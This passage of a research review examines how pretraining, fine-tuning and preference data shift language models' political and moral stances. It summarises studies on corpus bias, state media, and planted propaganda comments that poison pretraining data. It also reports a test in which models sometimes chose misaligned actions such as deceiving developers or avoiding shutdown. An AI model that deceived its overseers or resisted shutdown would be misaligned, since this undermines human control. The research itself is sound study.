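Ceron and colleagues class the four policies with positive scores as left-wing and the four with negative scores as right-wing. A model that took the left-wing side on all eight issues with equal strength would have a correlation of 0.91 with RefinedWeb, higher than Falcon 2's 0.88, even if it had learned nothing about how the corpus differs from issue to issue. Falcon 2's correlation could therefore reflect a general lean to the left, whatever the source of that lean.

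The columns for RefinedWeb and the Pile are nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.997. If Falcon 2's answers have a correlation of 0.88 with RefinedWeb, their correlation with the Pile must be between about 0.84 and 0.91. Falcon 2 therefore matches the Pile, which it never trained on, about as well as it matches its own corpus. The four pretraining datasets have an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so the study can't show that a model picked up its stances from its own corpus rather than from something all these corpora share, or from some other influence that pushes models the same way.

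The labels could also be biased, because they came from language models that may have learned from similar text what counts as left-wing or neutral. When Ceron and colleagues tested the models' left–right labels against people's ratings of news articles, the models found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. If the models made the same mistakes on the corpora, the true imbalance would be larger than the table shows.

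As another check, the team counted documents from 94 American news sites, classed as left- or right-leaning using human ratings of their articles. In the three datasets that record web addresses, between 80% and 86% of these documents came from left-leaning sites. This agrees with the labels, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because 74 of the 94 sites were left-leaning, so a corpus with equal numbers of documents from each site would reach 79%. The count also included only documents that the language models had already labelled left or right.

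Some details fit the idea that the data matter. Law and order has one of the weakest scores in most of the datasets, and most of the models have only weak stances on it. The Olmo 3 base model already leans the same way as its post-trained versions, so post-training can't be the only source of the lean. Ceron and colleagues say their result is an association and doesn't show that changing the data would change a model's behaviour. They also don't argue that developers should balance the left and the right in a corpus.

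The study also treats forum threads, newspaper articles and company blog posts alike, so it can't show how much any online community contributed to the lean.

### Value labels on preference data

In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) applied value labels to post-training data. They sorted 6,501 conversations from an Anthropic preference dataset into seven categories by hand, trained a classifier on the results, and used it to label the whole dataset and two others. In a check of 500 of the classifier's labels, 84% were correct.

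Information seeking (37%) and wisdom and knowledge (31%) were the most common categories in the conversations labelled by hand, and justice and rights (3%) was the least common. In the full datasets, wisdom and knowledge made up 78% of WebGPT Comparisons (from OpenAI), 67% of a set of answers written by GPT-4, and 34% of the Anthropic data. Justice and rights stayed below 2% in every dataset.

These figures mostly describe what people ask chatbots about. A question about where to get a flu vaccination counts as information seeking, but it is little evidence of what either party cares about. A rare category can also have a large influence, just as a community with a tiny share of a corpus can.

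Comparing the preferred and rejected answers is more informative, because preference optimization trains a model towards the former and away from the latter. Any values it teaches must therefore lie in the difference between them. But the labels hardly differ. Wisdom and knowledge made up 33.84% of the preferred versions and 33.71% of the rejected ones, and justice and rights made up 1.76% of both. One reason may be that the classifier processed at most 128 tokens of each text, while the two versions of a conversation typically differ only in the final reply. Even without that limit, the labels would not distinguish a good answer about slavery from an appalling one, because they record whether a text is relevant to a value and not the stance it takes.

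### Text with a traceable source

A model's answers are easier to link to its training data when the text has distinctive wording and a known origin. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) used news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus, for documents that shared long sequences of words with these articles. They found 3.1 million, which was 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

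Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest had spread elsewhere on the web. If a forum member pastes in part of an official article, a classifier labelling the forum's text will count the article's values as the community's.

Waight and colleagues then looked for effects on models. Commercial models could complete 3% to 10% of the distinctive phrases the team tested, which suggests that the text was in their training data. The team also further pretrained Llama 2, an open model, on scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on similar subjects had a weaker effect, so the result isn't simply due to training on Chinese news.

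The evidence for commercial models is indirect. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same political questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China's government 75% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions that weren't about China. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, models' answers in the local language also tended to be more favourable to the government where the press was less free.

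Other differences between languages could explain part of this pattern. Chinese text by ordinary people may also be more favourable to China than English text is, and countries with little press freedom differ from the rest in many other ways. Waight and colleagues accept that none of their studies is decisive alone, but argue that state influence on the training data best explains the combined results. The extra pretraining of Llama 2 makes this more convincing than a correlation alone, although nobody outside the companies knows how closely it resembles their own training.

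The effect of language seems to conflict with what Durmus and colleagues found when they translated survey questions, but the two studies covered different topics. A model's answers about a country's leaders probably draw on text that exists mainly in that country's language, whereas text about marriage or the economy is plentiful in English.

People can also plant text deliberately. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied whether comments on public web pages could carry propaganda into a corpus. They simulated this on archived pages, without posting anything on real sites. Most of the pages failed Olmo 3's filters, but the filters removed pages with planted comments only slightly more often than pages with ordinary comments. The filters evaluate whole documents and aren't designed to detect manipulation.

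The team then trained small models on text that included planted claims favouring one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. When these claims made up 0.1% of the training tokens, the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of tests, compared with 52.5% for a model trained without them. Supervised fine-tuning on clean data reduced the difference to less than three percentage points, though the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect. These models are tiny by current standards and the claims were about brands rather than values, but the result suggests that a clear change to a base model's defaults, made through pretraining data, may largely disappear by the time people use the assistant.

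## Experiments that change the text a model is pretrained on

A correlation between a corpus and a model's answers can have many causes, so some researchers isolate the text's effect by changing the text and keeping everything else the same. Their experiments provide good evidence on whether text can shift the values a model's answers favour, patchy evidence on how much text that takes, and almost no evidence on whether ordinary community text does it at its normal share of a corpus.

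Pretraining a model from scratch is expensive, so many of these experiments continue the pretraining of an existing model. The model goes on learning to predict words, but only from the new text. Because this text comes last and isn't mixed with other text, its effects are easier to see, but they are probably also larger than they would be if the text were a small part of a large corpus.

### Training on one community at a time

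Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, built six corpora of about equal size, one each for left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral text from Reddit and from news sites. They removed hateful posts with a classifier because they wanted to study the effect of respectable text. They then continued pretraining two 2019 models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on each corpus. No version of either model has more than about 1.5 billion parameters.

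They measured the results with the Political Compass test, which uses 62 statements to give a social score from −10 (liberal) to +10 (conservative) and an economic score from −10 (left) to +10 (right). RoBERTa fills in missing words, so they left out the verb in "I ... with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words like "agree" and "disagree". Training on left-leaning subreddits moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Most of the other changes were much smaller. On average, the Reddit corpora moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and its economic score by 0.61, while the news corpora moved them by 0.64 and 0.90. Text written after Donald Trump took office in January 2017 pushed most of the models further from the centre than earlier text did, so the age of a Reddit archive may matter too.

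Khan and colleagues' warning about question format applies here. Rewording the questions could easily change a score by half a point, but is unlikely to change it by six. A corpus full of arguments might also make a model more likely to answer "disagree" whatever the statement, which would move the score without any change of opinion. Training RoBERTa for longer on more partisan text did not push its scores to the extremes.

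Feng and colleagues also trained the RoBERTa models to detect hate speech and misinformation, using the same labelled examples for each. Overall performance hardly differed, but the models made different mistakes. On hate speech against Black people, the model trained on left-leaning subreddits scored 89.8 and the one trained on right-leaning subreddits scored 88.0. On hate speech against white people, the scores were 85.1 and 86.9. The left-leaning models were also stricter with misinformation from right-leaning media, and the right-leaning models with misinformation from left-leaning media. The differences are small, but they suggest that a value classifier built on a pretrained model could pick up blind spots from that model's corpus.

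Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022), in *CommunityLM*, tested whether a model trained on a community's text can predict the community's opinions. They collected about 4.76 million tweets from users who followed only Republican politicians, and as many from users who followed only Democratic ones, and trained one copy of GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on each set. Each copy completed phrases such as "Dr. Fauci is the" 1,000 times, and a sentiment classifier judged which copy was more favourable. They used this comparison to predict which party's supporters had rated each of 30 people and groups higher in a national survey.

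With the best of four phrasings, the models were right about 29 of the 30 on average. A simpler method, finding the tweets that mentioned each name and scoring their sentiment, got 28. GPT-3 Curie, a larger model with no extra training, also got 28 when the prompts began with "As a Democrat, I think" or the Republican equivalent, so a model pretrained on general text could already reproduce both parties' preferences fairly well. About two thirds of the tweets the small models produced with the best phrasing were copies of tweets in their training data.

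The third early study looked at attitudes towards social groups. Wald and Pfahler (2023), in *Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models*, trained six copies of GPT-Neo, which has 1.3 billion parameters, on between 1.5 and 2.8 million post-and-reply pairs each. The sources included r/WallStreetBets, a Christian forum, a Muslim forum, and r/NoNewNormal, a subreddit opposed to Covid restrictions that Reddit later banned. Each model answered 266 questions about social groups 50 times, and software scored the sentiment of the answers from −1 to 1. Here are the average scores for questions about Christians and Muslims:

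| Model | Christians | Muslims | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo before extra training | 0.300 | 0.170 | 0.130 |
| Trained on the Christian forum | 0.316 | 0.080 | 0.236 |
| Trained on the Muslim forum | 0.174 | 0.143 | 0.031 |
| Trained on r/NoNewNormal | 0.119 | −0.018 | 0.137 |

The two religious forums changed the difference in the expected directions. But the sentiment software treats the word "poor" as negative and "rich" as positive, so a model that repeats the question's wording will appear negative toward poor people. Comparing each model with the original GPT-Neo reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because extra training may change how often a model repeats the question. A model trained on a forum about a disease will also produce gloomy sentences about everyone.

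### Larger models

More recent work shows that training text can still shift models several times larger, though the best example uses encyclopedia articles rather than forum posts. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) took Wikipedia and Grokipedia articles on the same 52,304 subjects and trained separate copies of two Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, on each set. Grokipedia is written by xAI's model Grok, and other researchers have found its political content to be further right than Wikipedia's.

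Each copy then debated simulated left-wing and right-wing users over five turns, with each user arguing for or against a Political Compass statement. After training on Wikipedia, the 8-billion-parameter model was 13.1 percentage points more likely to accept a left-wing user's argument than a right-wing user's. After training on Grokipedia, it was 1.2 points less likely to do so. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the difference in favor of left-wing users was 8.6 points after training on Wikipedia and 0.1 points after training on Grokipedia.

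Other language models judged whether each argument had succeeded, but their judgments closely matched people's on a sample of 100 responses. The experiment measures whose arguments a model accepts, which is not quite the same as measuring its default values. Still, it is closer to real use than asking a model to fill in "agree" or "disagree", and the two versions of each model differed only in the articles they were trained on.

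Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, used real social media posts. They trained four models, with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, on about 1.2 million tokens from X. One set of posts was short and very popular, with more than 500 likes, reposts and replies. The other was long and had received no reaction at all. Every model then went through a small round of supervised fine-tuning. The team tested the models' reasoning and used a multiple-choice personality test that asks how to act in everyday situations. Llama 3, the 8-billion-parameter model, got these scores out of 100:

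| Measure | No X posts | Long, unpopular posts | Short, popular posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on science questions | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 |
| Agreeableness | 75.6 | 75.3 | 64.3 |
| Narcissism | 33.5 | 21.9 | 47.0 |
| Psychopathy | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |

Training on unpopular posts alone raised the psychopathy score from 2.2 to 39.7, so almost any extra training on X posts may change this measure a lot. The models trained on popular posts also became worse at reasoning, often skipping steps, which could affect their answers to a personality test. I trust the decline in reasoning more than the apparent change in personality.

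When Xing and colleagues selected posts by popularity alone, ignoring length, the reasoning score was 54.1 after training on the popular posts and 70.7 after training on the unpopular ones. Keeping only well-liked posts may therefore affect how well a model reasons, as well as which opinions the corpus contains. But the study compared the most popular 3% of posts with posts nobody reacted to, a much sharper contrast than a minimum of ten upvotes would create.

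### Removing text, and keeping some of it

A developer who dislikes what a community writes might remove it. The best evidence on the downsides of doing so comes from filters for toxic text, which means insulting, threatening, profane or sexually explicit text. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each on different versions of two corpora. For one group of models, they scored every document in C4 with Perspective, a toxicity classifier trained on forum comments, and removed documents that scored above various thresholds. They then trained every model on the same question-answering examples and tested it on questions from many fields.

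| Documents removed from C4 | Text kept | Change in question-answering performance |
|---|---|---|
| The least toxic | 92% | +1.7% |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |

Longpre and colleagues note that the losses in performance might come from training on less text. That can't be the whole explanation, because removing the least toxic 8% improved performance, as did removing the 9% of documents that a separate classifier rated lowest for quality. Toxic documents in C4 are also unusually long, so they may contain more to learn from.

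The filters reduced how much toxic text the models produced, but they also made the models worse at recognising toxicity. The models that recognised it best were trained on the corpus after its least toxic documents were removed. The same could happen with values. If a developer removed every post hostile to tradition, the resulting model might rarely produce attacks on tradition but often fail to recognise them.

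Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, went further and added toxic text on purpose. They pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan text made up 0% to 25% of the training data, which totaled 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models for each percentage to reduce the influence of chance.

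Their explanation for what followed concerns how a model stores concepts. Inside a model, a concept such as toxicity corresponds roughly to a direction in a space with many dimensions. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions have to overlap. If **v**ᵢ is the direction for concept *i*, with length 1, its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other concept:

*E*ᵢ = max |**v**ᵢ · **v**ⱼ|, over all *j* ≠ *i*.

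A concept's entanglement is 0 if its direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it coincides with one of them. If the directions for toxicity and slang are 60° apart, their overlap is 0.5, so moving the model one unit away from toxicity also moves it half a unit away from slang. A developer who makes the model more polite this way also makes it less able to talk informally.

Li and colleagues first studied entanglement in a tiny network that had to fit 12 patterns into four dimensions. A group of patterns that was rare in the training data had high entanglement, which fell towards the average as they added examples. They then trained simple classifiers to detect toxicity from the internal activity of the Olmo models. Average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher for the model trained with 25% 4chan text than for the one trained with none, but the number of components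 that were especially good at detecting toxicity also grew.

The practical test was whether developers could reduce toxicity more easily afterwards. One method was steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from the toxic direction while it writes. These are toxicity scores out of 100 on one set of prompts:

| Treatment after pretraining | C4 only | C4 with 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
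| A prompt asking for respectful answers | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference optimization | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The model pretrained with 4chan text was more toxic than the C4-only model before treatment but less toxic after every treatment. Strong steering lowered its toxicity score to 2.6 but badly damaged its general ability to predict text. Weak steering is the better example because it did much less damage and still left this model less toxic than strong steering left the C4-only model. With steering, the benefit of adding 4chan text peaked at 10% and shrank when more was added.

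Li and colleagues leave to later research whether this works for anything other than toxicity. It might well work for values. A model trained on very little text by religious conservatives may not represent tradition distinctly, which would make it hard for a developer to strengthen or weaken that value without changing other things. This would be a reason to keep a community's text even if the developer doesn't want its values as the model's defaults.

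Values differ from toxicity in that Schwartz's neighbouring values have compatible motives, whereas the patterns in the tiny network were unrelated to one another. A model that understands tradition and conformity well should represent them as related, so pushing it towards one will probably always pull it towards the other. Although more text can help a model distinguish concepts it has confused, it can't separate values that go together in people's lives. The experiment also measured toxicity and general ability, not political opinions, so it doesn't show whether the treated models had kept some of 4chan's views in politer language.

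### Adding text written for the purpose

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, studied whether pretraining on text about AI affects how models behave. They compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters and pretrained on about 550 billion tokens. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same text after a word-based filter had removed most discussion of AI. For the other two, they added documents written by other language models, which made up about 1% of the data. One model's added documents described AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and the other's described AI systems behaving well.

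The test had 4,174 questions, each offering an AI assistant a choice between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The team based 2,671 of the questions on articles and similar sources, and the synthetic documents covered the situations in these questions. The other 1,503 came from textbooks, and no synthetic documents covered them. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

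| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a far larger effect than the bad ones, and their effect extended to the textbook questions. This is strong evidence that pretraining text can change which actions a model favours. But the documents were unusually well suited to the task. There were about 2,800 for each article question, and they explained why the AI had rejected the alternative. No online community writes with such a consistent purpose. Because pretraining is expensive, the team also trained each model only once, although differences as large as 45% against 9% are unlikely to be due to chance.

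All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI, so a large part of the difference survived. Surprisingly, the model trained on the bad examples ended up less misaligned than the model trained on ordinary text, which resembles what Li and colleagues found with 4chan. A developer therefore can't assume that a shift in the base model will survive post-training or keep the same direction.

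This seems at odds with Graf and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning removed most of the effect of planted claims about brands. Their largest model was about a fifth of the size, and the claims made up 0.1% of the text rather than 1%. The topics differed too, so it isn't clear which difference matters most.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, tried to teach a language model compassion for animals through midtraining, an extra stage between pretraining and post-training. They trained one copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on about 2,500 synthetic reports that presented concern for animals as normal and sensible, and another copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. They then tested both copies on 26 questions about animal welfare, and another language model judged the answers.

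| Ordinary fine-tuning examples added afterwards | Trained on reports | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The reports' much larger effect doesn't show that they work better than questions and answers, because the model trained on them learned from 27 times as much text. It learned from 5.12 million tokens about compassion, while the other model, whose training counted only the answers, learned from 0.19 million. Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge this limitation.

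Brazilek and Tidmarsh list as a contribution that the effect survives later fine-tuning, but the advantage over the other model had almost disappeared after 5,000 ordinary examples. Tice and colleagues' effect lasted, even though their supervised fine-tuning alone used 2.15 million conversations. One possible reason is that Brazilek and Tidmarsh added their reports after post-training, while Tice and colleagues added theirs before it. The test may also reward skill at answering questions, since the other model's score rose from 40.4% to 51.7% after training that had nothing to do with animals.

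Models trained on the animal reports also showed more compassion for people than models trained on reports about urban density, although the animal reports never mentioned people. Training meant to change a single value may therefore change others too. This is roughly what one would expect from Schwartz's theory, which places concern for nature and concern for people close together.

### How much text it takes

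The experiments used very different amounts of text:

| Study | Text under test | Share of the training stage |
|---|---|---|
| Xing and colleagues | 1.2 million tokens | All of it |
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | 5.1 million tokens | All of it |
| Jiang and colleagues | 100 million tokens per party, repeated ten times | All of it |
| Tice and colleagues, added at the end | 500 million tokens | Half |
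| Li and colleagues, 10% version | About 2 billion tokens | 10% |
| Tice and colleagues, added throughout | 5.5 billion tokens | About 1% |

Training on a few million tokens can clearly change a model with 8 billion parameters if those tokens come last and aren't mixed with other text. Tice and colleagues give the best evidence that timing matters. Among their post-trained models, the one trained on good examples throughout pretraining chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time. One trained on them only in a final stage, with less than a tenth as much synthetic text, did so 15.2% of the time. A community's share of the last stage may therefore matter much more than its share of the whole corpus.

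Extrapolating from these results to smaller amounts of text would be risky, because the effect does not always grow with the amount. In Xing and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3's psychopathy score was 39.7 with no popular posts in the training mix, 29.4 when they made up half of it, and 74.1 when they made up 80%. Feng and colleagues found that more partisan text did not reliably make a model more partisan. Nobody has established a minimum amount below which text has no effect on values. Any such minimum probably depends on how consistent the text is and how much other text on the subject the model was trained on.

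### Community text at its natural share

To find out what a community contributes to a normal model, researchers would have to pretrain two models on the same corpus, one with the community's text and one without, and compare the values their answers favour. A search found no such experiment.

The closest experiment is by Longpre and colleagues, who removed one group of sources at a time from the Pile. Removing its "social" sources, 1.2% of the corpus, changed the model's scores for producing toxic text, recognising it and answering questions by less than half a percent on average. Removing a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, 6.9% of the corpus, reduced the toxicity of the model's writing by 5.2%. So a source of ordinary text can measurably affect a model at its natural share of the corpus. But neither test measured values, and the views a model expresses on religion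 or authority could change while its toxicity stayed the same.

Tice and colleagues' filter also removed text that appeared at its natural share of the pretraining data. It removed 9.3% of the data and reduced misaligned choices on the article questions from 45% to 31%. But writing about AI is a special case because it supplies nearly everything a model can learn about how an AI assistant behaves, and few communities supply that much of what a model can learn about a subject.

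Some indirect evidence also suggests that ordinary pretraining text has a limited effect on a model's politics. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) places three base models mostly near the American political centre and their post-trained versions close to strong Democrats. But Ceron and colleagues found that Olmo 3's base model already leaned left.

Removing one community could have a large effect on a model's answers about that community's own subject and an almost undetectable effect elsewhere. In the earlier blue-door example, removing r/HOA would cut the best prediction for "fair" from 32% to 20%, which is easy to notice. If r/HOA instead wrote only 0.1% of a corpus's passages about rules in general, with the same difference in opinion, removing it would change the prediction by 0.001 × (0.8 − 0.2), or 0.06 percentage points. Researchers would need about 3.6 million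 sampled answers from each model to detect that reliably, even if two training runs never differed by chance.

Researchers could avoid the sampling problem by reading the models' probabilities directly, and they could start by removing a whole site instead of one forum. Dolma 1.6 lists Reddit as a separate source, so removing it would be easy. The experiment also doesn't have to take much computing time. Each of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 hours of processor time, but Li and colleagues trained theirs in under 200. At that size, a team could train several models with Reddit and several without, and see whether the difference between the two groups was larger than the differences within them.

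## Experiments on what post-training keeps, changes or overrides

People almost always use assistants rather than base models. Assistants have gone through supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization and often reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training reinforces the ones that score well. If these stages set an assistant's values regardless of the corpus, choosing community text by its value labels would be wasted effort. Tice and colleagues found that an effect of pretraining text could last through post-training, but their text was unusually well suited to producing a lasting effect.

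Post-training uses far less data than pretraining. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model had six trillion tokens in its main pretraining mix, then about 260,000 pairs of answers for preference optimization and 105,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. If each pair held 1,000 tokens, the pretraining mix would be about 23,000 times as large as the preference data. But post-training comes last and consists almost entirely of an assistant answering requests, so its influence could be far out of proportion to its size.

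Two groups of researchers have reached conclusions that seem to conflict. One found that supervised fine-tuning quickly sets a model's stances. The other found differences between base models that remained after training on tens of thousands of human preferences, and in one case hundreds of thousands.

### How fine-tuning sets stances

In *Value Drifts* (2025), Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues fine-tuned four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They trained separate copies on two public datasets. WildChat supplied about 256,000 training examples from real conversations between people and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Alpaca supplied about 47,000 examples of tasks and answers written by an older OpenAI model.

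The team tested the models throughout training with 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics. One question was "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" Each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that an answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them.

Training the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat raised its average probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, while training on Alpaca raised it by only 0.01. Alpaca instead raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. The WildChat change came close to its peak within the first 9% of training steps.

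These differences match the training data. Among examples related to the 11 topics, 72% of those in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Neither dataset was meant to teach a view on immigration. GPT-3.5 tended to avoid taking sides, and a Llama model trained on its answers learned to do the same. Much of what fine-tuning teaches may therefore come from the post-training of an earlier assistant.

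A model that answers neutrally may still be able to voice the views in its corpus. Alpaca's supportive answers were common across topics, so they could also reflect a general tendency to agree. The study measures changes in default answers well, but it can't show whether a model's priorities changed or only the way it expresses them.

Bhatia and colleagues then applied preference optimization, using two popular datasets and three training methods. They describe the resulting changes as minimal, and most of the changes they list for abortion, immigration and climate change were 0.13 or less. But support on climate change rose by 0.20 with one method and 0.27 with another, which isn't trivial compared with the 0.38 from fine-tuning.

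Bhatia and colleagues attribute the generally small changes to the data. The preferred and rejected answers usually differed in style or length but took similar stances, much as Obi and colleagues had found with their value labels. To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues had a language model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one for and one against a position. They trained some models to prefer the supportive answers and others to prefer the opposing ones.

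With these data, the results depended heavily on the training method. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones, raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama's support for immigration by 0.53 when support was the preferred stance. When opposition was preferred, the model moved only part of the way toward it. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a model to earn high scores from a reward model, left its support almost unchanged in both cases. PPO includes a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model, and weakening that penalty allowed larger changes. Preference optimization can therefore change a model's stances, but ordinary preference data may provide little signal for doing so.

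Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (SFT is supervised fine-tuning) reports similar evidence from much larger models. It compares the released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The two versions of each model scored similarly on tests of moral dilemmas, unsafe answers, unnecessary refusals and cheating on programming tasks. The researchers warn that this may not hold for other model families or later versions of Gemini. The comparison also can't separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of pretraining, because every version had gone through both.

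### What later training can undo

A developer who finds an unwanted preference in a model will probably try to train it away. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested how well this works by controlling the mix of opinions in the training data. They chose Pew survey questions where two groups' most common answers differed, such as 200 questions that divided Democrats from Republicans. They fine-tuned three base models on reworded versions of some of these questions, varying the share of examples that gave one group's answers from 0% to 100%.

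The models exaggerated the imbalance in their training data. If 70% of the examples gave the Democratic answer, a model typically gave the Democratic answer to more than 70% of the questions its training had covered. This also happened when the team counted the probabilities of all the options, so it wasn't only a result of picking each model's most likely answer. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers stayed much closer to the proportions in the data.

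Liu and colleagues then tried to reverse the preferences in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They started with 11 versions, whose answers ranged from almost entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. A second round of supervised fine-tuning brought every version to an even split when the new data were between 40% and 60% Democratic. With DPO, balanced data left the models close to where they had started, and changing a strong preference required a clear majority of opposing examples. Some training sequences that included a form of reinforcement learning couldn't produce an even split with any mix of data.

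Models that gave similar answers could differ in how easily those answers changed, which a survey of the finished models would not show. To measure this, the team partly reversed the last stage of training and counted how many answers switched to the other party's. In models with two training stages, 59% of answers switched if the model's answers had gone from Republican to Democratic, compared with 1% if they had leaned Democratic all along.

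All of these preferences came from fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't measure how well preferences from pretraining last. It does show that a later stage can hide an earlier preference without removing it, and that preferences can spread through unrelated data. The team fine-tuned smaller models on a partisan model's answers to questions about mathematics, general knowledge and common sense. The smaller models moved towards its political preferences, although the questions didn't ask for opinions.

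### What reward models inherit

A reward model usually starts as a language model. Developers then train it on pairs of answers until it tends to give the answer people preferred a higher score. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied whether the original language model still affects those scores. They examined ten leading reward models, six built on Meta's Llama 3 family and four on Google's Gemma 2.

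They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and looked at the scores for words that psychologists associate with agency or communion. Agency concerns individual goals ("freedom", "success", "ability"), and communion concerns relationships ("love", "family", "friends"). These categories overlap with some of Schwartz's values, such as self-direction and benevolence, but are much broader.

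Across 27 versions of the question, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for 27 questions about the worst thing, as expected if the scores reflect approval. The difference was of medium size, and both groups had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring answers. The Llama-based models had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words on average, while the Gemma-based models had five communion words and no agency words.

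Differences in preference data can't explain all of this. One developer trained two reward models on the same preferences, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to forms of "love", and the Llama version to forms of "freedom". Christian and colleagues also found the split before any post-training, in the probabilities that two of the underlying base models gave to agency and communion words.

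To compare language models directly, they used a result from the mathematics of preference training. In theory, this training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. The calculation also works backwards. Given any two models, one can work out the reward that would have turned the first into the second. Apart from a scaling factor and a constant, the implicit reward for turning Gemma into Llama is

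log (probability Llama gives the answer / probability Gemma gives it).

Suppose Gemma answers "Love" 60% of the time and "Freedom" 5% of the time, while Llama answers "Love" 15% of the time and "Freedom" 40%. The implicit reward is log(0.15/0.60) = −1.39 for "Love" and log(0.40/0.05) = 2.08 for "Freedom". Training that turned Gemma into Llama would have to reward "Freedom" and penalise "Love".

The raw formula can give a high reward to answers that neither model is likely to produce. If Gemma gives a meaningless string a probability of one in a billion and Llama gives it one in a million, the string's implicit reward is 6.9, higher than that of "Freedom". Christian and colleagues therefore multiply each reward by the average of the two probabilities. In this example, the results are −0.52 for "Love", 0.47 for "Freedom" and almost zero for the meaningless string.

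With real models, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, and the gap generally grew with model size. The models were post-trained and had 1 to 70 billion parameters. However, the result comes from a single question with one-word answers.

### How much preference data closes the gap

Christian and colleagues next trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma, using the same data and settings. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. With a second dataset, they varied the number of pairs from 13,000 to 106,000, and it took about 100,000 to largely remove the gap.

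That figure doesn't apply generally. When they repeated the experiment with a Qwen model, which favoured communion more than Gemma did, the gap between Qwen and the other two remained after about 100,000 pairs. They also tested Llama and Gemma reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs, and still found a large gap. The training method for those models is designed to preserve some of the original language model's abilities, which may also preserve its biases.

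The evidence shows that the choice of base model matters, but not that community text is the reason. The companies haven't disclosed the two corpora, so the study can't establish that Llama learned from people who prize freedom and Gemma from people who prize love. Llama and Gemma may differ in how much forum text they learned from, but also in their filters, languages, machine-written text and training settings. The team's own reward models also started from post-trained versions of Llama and Gemma, so the companies' post-training may have contributed to the gap.

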